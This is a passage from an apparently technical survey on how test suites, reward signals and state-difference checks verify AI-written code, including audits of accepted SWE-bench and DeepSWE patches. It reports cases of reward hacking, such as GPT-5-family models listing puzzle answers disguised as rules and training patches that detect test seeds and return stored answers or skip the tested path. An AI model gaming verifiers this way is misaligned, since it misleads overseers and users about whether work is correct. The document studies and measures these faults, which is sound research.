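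In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) relied more heavily on reference solutions and dropped the separate validator. They used only problems with at least two solutions that passed the existing tests. For each problem, a language model wrote code to generate 80 regular inputs and 20 corner cases. They kept an input if both solutions produced the same output within the time and memory limits. If something went wrong, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to three times. The resulting dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

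Fu and colleagues are right that validators miss inputs on which correct solutions give different outputs, but agreement between reference solutions doesn't show that an input is valid. Suppose a problem specifies that a list is never empty. Given an empty list, both reference solutions might print 0 while a third, equally correct program crashes. The agreement check would keep this input and reject the third program, whereas a good validator would remove the input. The two checks catch different mistakes, so I see no reason to choose between them when both take little compute.

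Discarding inputs on which solutions disagree also removes useful tests. Liu and colleagues found the faults in HumanEval because two solutions disagreed. An input that one of two experienced programmers handles incorrectly is probably hard for language models too, yet an automatic pipeline deletes it. Somebody could settle these cases by hand for 164 tasks, but hardly for 27,000.

Two solutions can also agree on a wrong output if they share a mistake. The reference solutions in *Klear-CodeTest* qualified by passing the existing tests, which the new suite is supposed to improve on. Some came from a collection of verified solutions to TACO, a large set of contest problems whose tests language models helped write. According to He and colleagues, solutions checked only by TACO's tests are at most moderately reliable, because those tests accept some wrong programs.

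### Problems with several valid answers

Most test suites compare the program's output with the expected text, which can reject correct programs when more than one answer is right. One AtCoder problem requires the quotient of two numbers with an error of at most 0.001. A correct program printed ten decimal places and failed TACO's tests because the expected text had a different number of digits.

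Such problems need a special checker, a small program that decides whether an answer is acceptable. He and colleagues found that 25.4% of their problems needed one, and had GPT-4o write the checkers. Some checkers only need to convert text to numbers or ignore the order of a list. Others don't need the reference answer. For example, Codeforces 1096A gives a range of integers and asks for two different numbers in it such that one divides the other. The checker accepts any pair that meets these conditions, even if the reference solution printed a different one.

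Generated checkers are a weak point. Fu and colleagues tested theirs on 700 problems and counted a checker as valid if its pass rate was above 95% on 100 tests. At first, only 334 met this standard. After a language model reviewed and repaired them, 426 did, and the other 39% still failed. The standard also seems too easy, since a checker that accepts every answer would presumably meet it.

### How accurate the larger suites are

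Measuring a test suite requires knowing which programs are correct. To find out, He and colleagues ran some programs on archived official tests from AtCoder and submitted others to Codeforces, which judged them with hidden tests. The comparison covered 1,253 problems, with ten programs per problem from each of three language models, and 800 Codeforces problems with programs written by people. The table gives precision, followed by recall (the share of correct programs that the suite accepts).

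| Author of the programs | TACO tests | CodeContests tests | HardTestGen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% / 78.9% | 61.8% / 89.6% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

He and colleagues report an average gain in precision of 11.22 percentage points across both older suites and all four rows, but the gain varies a good deal. It is about 14 points against CodeContests alone and about 8 against TACO, and it is largest for the weakest model. On programs written by people, TACO has the higher precision, although it also rejects many more correct programs.

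Much of the gain for the 7-billion-parameter model came from the kinds of input described above. With LLMGen alone, precision on that model's programs was 42.4%. Adding the random generators raised it to 64.7%, and then adding HackGen raised it to 79.2%, while recall fell by less than one point in total. For programs written by people, HackGen added only about 2 points.

Difficulty matters even more. On the hardest group of problems, precision for the same small model rose from 17.8% with TACO's tests to 55.9% with HardTestGen's, but 44% of the programs that HardTestGen's tests accepted were still wrong.

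The exact figures in the table may not reflect a model's normal output. On Codeforces, He and colleagues submitted 5% of the programs on problems where the three suites agreed and 50% where the suites conflicted. Unless the researchers corrected for this, disputed programs are overrepresented.

The accuracy figures for *Klear-CodeTest* are harder to use. Fu and colleagues report that their tests accept 91.4% of correct programs and reject 87.8% of wrong ones, slightly better than the generated tests in CodeContests. But they labelled a program correct if it passed both the old tests and their new ones, which means a wrong program that passes them all counts as correct. By this definition, their tests should accept 100% of correct programs, so it's unclear what the 91.4% measures. Using an outside judge such as Codeforces to label the programs avoids the problem.

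### Training a model to write tests

HackGen relies on guesses about what flawed programs might look like. A model that sees the actual programs could write tests that target their mistakes, and several groups now train models to do this. The reward is hard to choose. A model rewarded for tests that the reference solution passes can write trivial ones such as `dedupe([]) == []`, which nearly every program passes. If it is instead rewarded for tests that programs fail, it can write wrong expected outputs, which correct programs fail too.

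Xu and colleagues train a model to write both programs and tests, rewarding it first for correct tests and then for tests that also expose wrong programs. In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution gives the stated output, and 0 otherwise. Copies of the examples in the problem statement earn nothing. The second stage begins once about 75% of the tests are correct. The model is then given one of its own recent wrong programs, and a test earns the reward only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong program fails it. The easier stage comes first because the smaller of their two models had almost no successes to learn from when it started with the stricter reward.

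The finished tests are mainly used to pick the best of several programs. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of TACO problems with one attempt per problem. When it wrote 16 programs and one test for each, and chose the program that passed the most tests, it solved 35.4%. Before training, the same procedure raised the score only from 14.4% to 18.7%.

Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on how often this selection goes wrong, assuming that at least one program is right and that the tests are independent. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output. Let δ be the share of tests that the reference solution passes and a given wrong program fails, taken for the wrong program that is hardest to catch. With N programs and K tests,

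$$\Pr[\text{a wrong program wins}]\le (N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

The first stage lowers α and the second raises δ. The bound explains the design well but guarantees little at the scale of the experiment. With 16 programs, 16 tests and a difference of 0.5 between δ and α, the bound is about 2, which doesn't constrain a probability. Bringing it below 5% takes 46 tests. If there is a wrong program that no test exposes, δ is zero and the bound doesn't apply.

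*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) combines both aims in one reward. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 32 tests. Each program's score is the share of official tests it passes. The reward for each new test is the mutual information between its verdicts and these scores, which measures how much the verdicts reduce uncertainty about the scores. The reward is zero unless higher-scoring programs tend to pass the test and lower-scoring ones tend to fail it.

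A trivial test that every program passes reveals nothing and earns no reward. A test with a wrong expected output usually fails every program, so it earns no reward either. If only the worse programs pass it, the second condition removes its reward. The method therefore discourages unsound tests without running them against a reference solution. Using the share of tests passed instead of pass or fail gives the model a training signal early on, when hardly any program passes every test.

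The estimate is rough with only 16 programs. If each program has a different score, any test that some pass and others fail gets full credit for separating them, and only the direction of the correlation distinguishes a good test from one that separates them by chance.

Tests from one model also tend to resemble each other. If 16 tests have an average correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent ones. Nunez and Najafirad therefore remove tests that repeat an input and prefer tests whose pattern of passes and failures differs from the rest. Their method keeps 16 of the 32 tests, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average first-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks from 30.2% to 35.9%. A competing method that also trains one model in both roles reached 34.5%.

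Both methods rely on the official tests to define "wrong", which is an important limitation here. Xu and colleagues define a wrong program as one that fails at least one of the dataset's tests. An incorrect program that passes them all never appears among the targets, so the model is not trained to catch false positives.

The information reward can even discourage rejecting programs that the official tests wrongly accept. Suppose four programs have official scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second is Program A, which sorts its output and shouldn't have passed. A new test that accepts the first two programs and rejects the others earns 1 bit. A better test, which also rejects Program A, earns only 0.31 bits because its verdicts no longer match the official scores. Trained test writers may still catch such programs by generalising from the errors they have seen, and the programs they write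 clearly improve. But in both methods the official tests still set the reward for writing programs, so neither experiment shows what happens when the new tests set it instead.

### Checks that need no known output

Apart from a few that use special checkers, all the suites described so far need the correct output for each input. Two other kinds of check avoid this requirement. Property-based testing checks a condition that every valid output must meet. Metamorphic testing runs a program on an input and on a transformed version of it, then checks that the two outputs are related in the right way.

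`dedupe` removes duplicates and keeps first occurrences in order, so its output should contain no repeats and the same set of values as the input. Program A is wrong but satisfies both properties on every list. It fails a third property, that values appear in the order of their first occurrence. Only one output per input satisfies all three, so here they could replace the reference solution. Most tasks are harder to check this fully. In a shortest-route task, for example, it's easy to check that a route exists and has the stated length, but much harder to check that no shorter one exists.

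A metamorphic check for the same task swaps the values 1 and 2. The official test input [1, 1, 2] becomes [2, 2, 1], and the correct result changes from [1, 2] to [2, 1]. Program A returns [1, 2] both times, and Program C, with its table of three answers, stops with an error. The check catches both without anyone having to work out a new expected output. However, programs that return an unchanged copy of the input or always return an empty list also pass. Passing may therefore be very weak evidence on its own that a program is correct, although failing does show that it is wrong.

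The relation also has to follow from the instruction. If the task asked for a sorted result, a test that swaps values in this way would reject correct programs.

A time limit can test a program even when the correct output is unknown. When a problem has no reference solution, He and colleagues include one input of the maximum size, and a program passes that test if it finishes in time. For smaller inputs, they ask a language model to write a slow program that tries every possibility, and they use its outputs as the expected ones. Such a program is often easier to get right than a fast one. On 165 AtCoder problems, this approach accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, while AceCoder, which has the language model write the expected outputs directly, accepted 32.5%. Both rejected between 2% and 3% of correct programs.

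### An invariance test for shortcuts

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues used a transformation of this kind to look for reward hacking in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). Their tasks are inductive logic puzzles, not ordinary programming. A model reads descriptions of several trains, including their cars and whether each train goes east or west, and has to write a logical rule that explains the directions. A typical answer would be "A train goes east if it has a red car." The usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

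A model can therefore pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east". This is Program C in another form. To detect it, Helff and colleagues check each answer on the original puzzle and on a copy that renames every train and car but keeps colours and other attributes the same. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list fails because the names it uses no longer exist. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

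The models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, took shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as models without such training, took none. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium one and 84 at the highest. The models took 458 shortcuts on the ten harder puzzle levels and 40 on the ten easier ones. Some shortcuts were disguised, as when GPT-5 wrote a list of individual cars that looked like a general rule.

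These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison alone can't show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one base model with the same procedure and changed only the verifier. With the usual verifier, a gap between the original and renamed scores appeared partway through training and kept growing, but it stayed near zero when the renamed check was the reward. This is good evidence that the usual verifier's weakness caused the shortcuts in that set-up. They leave open whether the result carries over to other kinds of reasoning.

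Renaming catches only rules that depend on names. A rule could still list the examples by identifying each eastbound train from its exact combination of colours and car lengths, and no change of names would expose it. Detecting such a rule would require testing it on new trains with known answers.

### What extra inputs cannot show

Even a very large test suite can miss rare faults. If the 764 tests in an average HumanEval+ task were random, a program that fails on one input in a thousand would pass all of them 47% of the time. Targeted inputs work better, but only against mistakes that a person or model anticipated.

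The 79% precision may not hold during training either, because He and colleagues measured it on programs from models that had never trained against their tests.

Testing on more inputs cannot detect side effects like Program B's or check requirements about how a program works. If the instruction is ambiguous, the reference solution's outputs on those inputs still reflect only one person's reading of it, and a program that follows another reasonable reading has more chances to fail.

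HardTestGen covers only programs that read and print text, not programs that keep state between operations, which He and colleagues leave to future work. For a patch to a large codebase, an input may include files, settings and a database as well as function arguments, and there is often just one trusted solution to compare with.

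## Comparing accepted patches with the reference fix

An auditor of repository patches has only the reference fix to compare against, so they can't check several trusted solutions against each other. They can still run an accepted patch and the reference fix on the same inputs and look for differences. Differences are common, and the hard part is deciding which are errors. Two audits of the same benchmark, published within about a month of each other, estimated that 0.9% and 43.5% of accepted patches are wrong.

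### Plausible patches and correct patches

Researchers ran into this problem before language models wrote patches. Around 2015, automated repair systems kept editing a faulty program until it passed its tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the output of three such systems. It called a patch plausible if it gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. The developers of GenProg, one of the three systems, had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2.

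Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, not whether its output was right. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. Most of the plausible patches, meaning those that did give the right output on the test inputs, were still wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

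They also repeated the GenProg runs that had produced wrong patches, using repaired scripts and new tests that exposed those patches. GenProg then produced no patches. The stronger tests kept wrong patches out, but they couldn't help the search reach a correct one. Similarly, stronger tests in RLVR can reject wrong solutions, but they can't help a model that never samples a correct one.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues objected to how researchers evaluated repair tools. If the same tests guide a repair and then judge it, they can't distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fits those tests. On programs that already passed most tests, Smith and colleagues found that the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also fitted their patches to the tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

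### How to compare two patches by running them

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that passed its official tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues first ran every existing test file in each repository, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed a test that the reference fix passes.

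To find further differences, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which works in four steps:

1. It skips patches that are identical to the reference fix apart from comments.
2. It runs the repository's tests with each patch and records the function calls. From these it picks up to ten functions that a test calls directly and that lead to the changed code.
3. It shows a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
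4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. A test counts if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. About 83% of the patches it flagged had passed all the existing tests.

One of these patches was for the algebra library SymPy. Users had reported that creating an ordinary point raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when they switched off automatic evaluation. The reference fix corrects the check for imaginary numbers, whereas the agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Ordinary points work with both patches, but the agent's patch also accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate. PatchDiff generated a test that creates such a point.

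Two ordinary test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences on 133 of the patches, while PatchDiff found differences for 56. But the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of their tests, because Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) uses a simpler version of the method. Rajan first compares the changed lines as text, ignoring spaces and comments, and sets aside patches that match the reference fix. For the others, Claude Opus 5.5 reads the issue, the reference fix and the candidate patch, then writes a short script, called a probe, that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It also marks whether the issue describes each input. Rajan runs the probe twice on the reference fix and drops any input whose two results differ. He then runs it once on the candidate and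 compares the remaining results with those from the reference fix.

The mark is the main advance over PatchDiff. For the `dedupe` function from the first section, the list [2, 1, 2] would count as a described case because the instruction asks for the original order. The input `None` would not count as one, and a program could reasonably handle it in several ways.

Neither method removes every unstable result. If an output is equally likely to be either of two values, the two runs on the reference fix agree half the time, and the candidate then differs half the time, so one such input in four looks like a real difference. PatchDiff's 20 runs handle this case but are less effective against rare failures. A test that fails 5% of the time with either patch has a 46% chance of meeting PatchDiff's condition.

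### Accepted patches in training data

Rajan ran his probes on patches that developers had already used to train models. The largest set comes from SWE-smith, whose tasks contain deliberately injected bugs, so the reference fix reverses the bug. SWE-smith released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) that it had used to fine-tune a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which patches it learned from, because each trajectory was kept for having a patch that passed them.

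Rajan extracted 3,973 patches, of which 280 matched the text of the reference fix. He probed one patch per task from the rest, in 12 repositories, and got a result for 873 patches. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. It judged 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

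Some of the wrong fixes are plain reward hacking. One skips the exact path that the test checks. Another, a more elaborate version of Program C, detects the random seeds used in the tests and returns answers from a stored table. Others could be honest mistakes with serious effects, such as a login component that no longer requires an encrypted connection.

Rajan repeated the audit on two more sets of training data, R2E-Gym and Open-SWE-Traces. R2E-Gym takes its tasks from real changes to open-source projects, and he probed patches from five of those projects. Open-SWE-Traces is a large NVIDIA collection, and he sampled patches from it across 229 repositories. He also checked accepted patches on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch. Those patches came from the five highest-scoring models on its leaderboard that had downloadable patches.

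| Source of the patches | Patches probed | Differ on some input | Differ on a stated case | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60.7% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | about 76% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | – | – | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard | 1,344 | – | 40.3% | 0.9% |

The rates in the last column can't be used to rank the datasets, because the later audits used a stricter rule. For SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, one review decided whether a difference was an error. For the other two datasets, a patch counted as wrong only if two separate model reviews both judged it wrong and a third, stricter review confirmed it. In Open-SWE-Traces, another 8 patches failed only one of the first two reviews. If all 8 were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%.

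In two of the nine confirmed cases from Open-SWE-Traces, the original pull request combined the fix with unrelated work, and the tests covered only the unrelated work. A patch that ignored the issue could therefore earn the full reward.

Rajan also found wrong passes in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. He rebuilt the final state of 142 accepted runs on 22 tasks, and 4 of the runs (2.8%) were wrong. One program was meant to draw random samples from a given distribution. It failed on skewed distributions but passed because the official check used only the normal distribution. Rajan chose these tasks mostly because their tests cover few of the stated requirements, so the rate for the whole benchmark may well be lower.

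### Why a difference is not yet an error

An issue rarely specifies every detail of the solution, so two correct patches can differ in, for example, the order of returned items, the wording of an error message, or the handling of invalid input. The reference fix may also include changes that nobody requested. This explains why R2E-Gym has more differences from the reference fix than SWE-smith but slightly fewer judged errors. A new feature has many valid implementations, whereas an injected bug usually has one obvious repair.

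The accepted patch can be better than the reference fix. Rajan reports that it followed the issue more closely in 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases.

Each column of the table therefore uses a narrower criterion than the one before it, which excludes many harmless differences but also some real errors. The SymPy patch above, for example, handles the case in the issue correctly but fails on one the issue doesn't mention, so it would not reach Rajan's review. Such patches are common among wrong ones. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged wrong, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke existing behaviour. In SWE-smith, nobody reviewed the 361 patches that differed from the reference fix only outside the issue, so the 6.9% probably underestimates the share of wrong patches.

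The share of patches judged wrong also depends on the reviewer. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with 56 of the first reviewer's 60 "wrong" verdicts and called 32 more patches wrong. The share is therefore 6.4% counting only patches that both reviewers called wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. A third review of 40 randomly chosen cases matched the first on 90%. But all the reviewers came from the same family of models and read the same evidence, including probes written by one of them. Their agreement shows that the verdicts are fairly consistent, but only human labels could show how often they are right, and Rajan states that no person labelled any of these cases.

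People also find it hard to decide whether a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that PatchDiff had flagged. They judged 22 (28.6%) wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches in their study were wrong. The true figure is higher if even a few of the undecided patches were wrong.

### Writing tests from the instruction

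Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, try to separate errors from harmless differences before running anything. Let B(T₀) be the behaviour that the official tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the instruction requires, and B(G) the behaviour of the reference fix. They assume that every task satisfies

$$B(T_0)\subseteq B(P)\subseteq B(G)$$

An accepted patch has passed the tests, so it can be wrong only where the instruction requires something the tests don't check. Plain differential testing compares the patch with the reference fix on all behavior, including choices the instruction leaves open. TestJack derives its tests from the instruction and uses the reference fix only to confirm the expected results.

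For each accepted patch, a GPT-5.5 agent splits the instruction into requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover. It then searches the patch for code that the tests never run, hard-coded answers and other faults. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must pass on the reference fix and fail on the patch. A second agent decides whether the instruction requires the tested behaviour, and it may not use the reference fix to infer requirements. TestJack counts a patch as refuted if at least one test survives this review.

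Such a test can catch errors like the one in GPT-5.6 Sol's patch for the music server Navidrome. The task asks for a new database column to store the paths of album images, but the one official test only checks that a folder scan lists the file `cover.jpg`. The patch passes that test, but it refers to the new column without creating it, so existing tests in the same repository fail with the message "no such column". The benchmark doesn't run those tests, which is the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in SWE-bench.

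Another task asks for a count of the book notes that a library site couldn't move because of a conflict. Its test contains only one conflict, and the accepted patch reports 1 whenever there is any conflict. In that case, it also doesn't move the notes that it could have moved. Yao and colleagues don't say whether the model was gaming the test, since the wording of the instruction could have led it to treat the whole move as one failure.

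Across five benchmarks, TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 accepted patches, or 34.4%. (For two of the benchmarks, the "patch" is the final state of the agent's container.)

| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The total mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the patches and 80% of the refutations. The other four benchmarks together have a refutation rate of 18.6%. The figure for SWE-Marathon comes from only two tasks.

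Yao and colleagues also tested SWE-ABS, an earlier method that strengthens each task's tests without using any agent's patch. In their rerun, its added tests rejected only 8.6% of the accepted DeepSWE patches. This result suggests that it helps to look at a patch before writing tests for it. The comparison can't show which method is more accurate, because Yao and colleagues score SWE-ABS against TestJack's verdicts.

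Unstated requirements are the weak point of this approach. A user might reasonably expect something that the instruction never mentions, and someone has to decide whether a patch without it should fail. Yao and colleagues propose a rule based on the models whose patches for the task were accepted. If most of those models skip the requirement, the instruction is considered at fault and the patches are not refuted. If at least half implement it, a patch without it is considered wrong.

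The rule is sensible but has an obvious flaw, which they acknowledge. Training on test results doesn't reward untested work, so most models trained this way may skip a requirement that any programmer would consider clear. The omission would then no longer count as an error under the rule.

Yao and colleagues applied the rule to tests from a cheaper version of TestJack and found ambiguous requirements in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. One task adds a setting called `is_following_end` to a scrolling text window, but the instruction doesn't specify its value when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 accepted patches implement one reading, the reference fix implements the other, and every patch fails a test for this case.

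### Why two audits of DeepSWE disagree

TestJack refutes 43.5% of accepted DeepSWE patches, while Rajan confirms errors in 0.9%. The gap is partly due to differences in the tasks and patches they checked. For TestJack, Yao and colleagues audited version 1.0 of the benchmark, with patches by many agents. Rajan used version 1.1, left out tasks whose weak tests already had a fix, and considered only patches from the top five models. TestJack also searches more thoroughly, because its agent can run code, revise its tests and look for faults specific to one patch, whereas Rajan's model writes a probe without seeing any results.

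These factors probably explain less than they seem to. Even with the simpler search, Rajan found that 40.3% of the patches differ from the reference fix on a requirement the instruction states, which is close to TestJack's rate, although on different patches. The two audits differ mainly in how they then decide whether a patch is wrong. In TestJack, one reviewing agent's approval is enough to refute a patch. In Rajan's audit, two models had to call a patch wrong independently, which reduced 542 patches to 47. In the final review, 12 of these were confirmed wrong, 20 were judged harmless and 15 remained uncertain. Even counting all 47 as wrong would give a rate of only 3.5%.

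The audit procedure also matters. A lighter version of TestJack audits a few patches per task in depth, then runs the resulting tests on all the others without reviewing each failure. On DeepSWE it rejected 64.0% of the accepted patches, but the full audit agreed with only about half of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous instructions. If the full audit is the standard, a patch that failed a test the reference fix passes was wrong only about half the time.

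Rajan's figure is a lower bound, as he says. The 43.5% is harder to interpret. Many patches fail tests that a model considers fair, but models made the final judgement in both audits. Experienced engineers could settle much of the question by labelling a random sample of the disputed patches.

Estimates of the share of accepted patches that are wrong are closer together for SWE-bench Verified. TestJack's estimate is 7.6%, while Wang and colleagues, who used human judgement and patches by older agents, estimate about 11%.

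### Tests that reject correct patches

All these audits start from accepted patches, so they can find false positives but not false negatives. The strongest evidence on false negatives comes from OpenAI's February 2026 post on SWE-bench Verified, the source of the SymPy and `get_annotation` examples in the first section. OpenAI selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these tasks.

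In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required particular implementation details, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked behaviour that the instruction doesn't mention, as in the SymPy task. The other 5.1% had various faults. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the total of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But these 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty, even though three experts had reviewed every task before it entered the benchmark.

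A model can sometimes pass such tests from memory. One task for the web framework Django requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes and added it, reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Using such tests as a training reward favours patches that reproduce the original change over equally good alternatives.

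OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. The faults fall into four types:

- Overly strict tests require details that the instruction leaves open. These are the narrow tests of the earlier audit.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. The earlier audit called these tests wide.
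- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.

The first three types cause false negatives, and low coverage causes false positives.

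An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and two groups reviewed them. In the first group, agents ran the tests and studied the code, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). The second group, with five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). For the types of fault that the agents reported, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

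The engineers and the agents differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and undercounted tasks with several faults. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which can expose overly strict tests but not tests that let wrong patches pass. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag received no further review. TestJack refuted 29.2% of accepted patches on the same benchmark, which also suggests that low coverage is more common than OpenAI found.

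Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, more than the 66% to 73% of tasks that OpenAI's reviews didn't flag as broken. So at least 8% of the tasks, or 14% by the engineers' count, must be both broken and solved. Some of these passes may come from weak tests or lucky guesses, and others from copying. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had taken solutions from the project's history.

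Outside researchers can't easily build on either audit. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings but not the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, a developer who wants to train on similar data can't remove the faulty tasks or check whether a new verifier would have caught them.

Comparing patches with the reference fix doesn't correct for strict tests and can make the problem worse. If a verifier rejects every patch that behaves differently from the reference fix, each arbitrary choice in that fix becomes a requirement. TestJack's reviewing agent guards against this, but the method still assumes that the official tests check only what the instruction requires, and OpenAI's audits show that this is often false. TestJack also assumes that the reference fix does everything the instruction requires. In Rajan's 15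 cases where the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did, the reference fix could fail a fair test of the disputed behaviour, and TestJack would then discard that test.

Faults of this kind have to be repaired in the task itself. Rajan reports that SWE-bench Pro V2 repaired or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks, about twice as many as OpenAI's engineers had called broken. The work took 404 engineer-hours, or about 33 minutes per original task.

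## Checking changes to state that no test reads

Program B in the first section returned the right list but also overwrote the caller's list, a fault that extra inputs alone can't expose. Other programs might delete a file, send a message twice or overwrite data that another part of the system needs. To catch such faults, a verifier has to check what the program changed.

### Postconditions and frame conditions

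A correct program must meet both a postcondition and a frame condition. The postcondition is what must be true when the program finishes, for example that each coworker has received a payment request. The frame condition is that nothing else has changed.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) traces the distinction to McCarthy and Hayes (1969) and Borgida and colleagues (1995). McCarthy and Hayes wanted machines to reason about actions in formal logic, where stating what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. To prove that someone can look up a number and then make a call, they had to add that the person still has a telephone after looking up the number. With n actions and m facts about the world, they might need n × m such statements. They called this the frame problem. Borgida and colleagues studied it in specifications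 of procedures, where a list of what a procedure does leaves open what else it may do.

Test suites have the same gap. Each assertion checks one fact about the result, so to enforce the frame condition with assertions, a test author would need one for everything that should have stayed the same.

### What a program can change

| State | Example of an unrequested change | How a verifier can observe it |
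|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Sorting the caller's list in place | Copy the argument before the call |
| Module globals and caches | Changing a library's default settings | Inspect them before the process ends |
| Files | Overwriting a file outside the project | Compare hashes of the directory tree |
| Permissions | Making a private key readable by everyone | Record access rights separately from file contents |
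| Database rows | Inserting an order twice | Save the tables before and after |
| Messages sent | Emailing a customer twice | Use a substitute mail server that records messages |

A verifier that inspects only the disk after the process ends will miss changes to arguments, globals and in-memory caches, because these disappear with the process. It will also miss messages the code sent to other machines.

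### Comparing the state before and after

A state-difference verifier works in six steps:

1. Reset the environment to a known state and take a snapshot.
2. Run the program.
3. Take a second snapshot.
4. Match the records in the two snapshots and list every addition, deletion and modification.
5. Remove differences in fields that somebody declared irrelevant beforehand, such as automatic ids and timestamps.
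6. Compare the remaining changes with the required and allowed ones. Reject the run if a required change is missing or a change is left over.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this method for 224 office tasks. Agents work with copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, each of which stores its state in database tables. Each task has assertions that specify the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of records. For a task that asks for one message in a certain channel, the assertion would require exactly one added message with that channel and suitable text, so posting the message twice would fail the check.

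Renaming the channel would break a more general rule, which Pysklo and colleagues call the closed-world invariant: every change must match an assertion or affect only ignored fields. If A(τ) is the set of assertions for task τ, a run scores

$$s(\tau)=\mathrm{clean}(\tau)\sum_{a\in A(\tau)}\mathrm{sat}(a)$$

where sat(a) is 1 if the assertion holds, and clean(τ) is 0 if there is any unexplained change. An agent that satisfies nine of ten assertions gets 9 points, or none if it also makes one stray edit.

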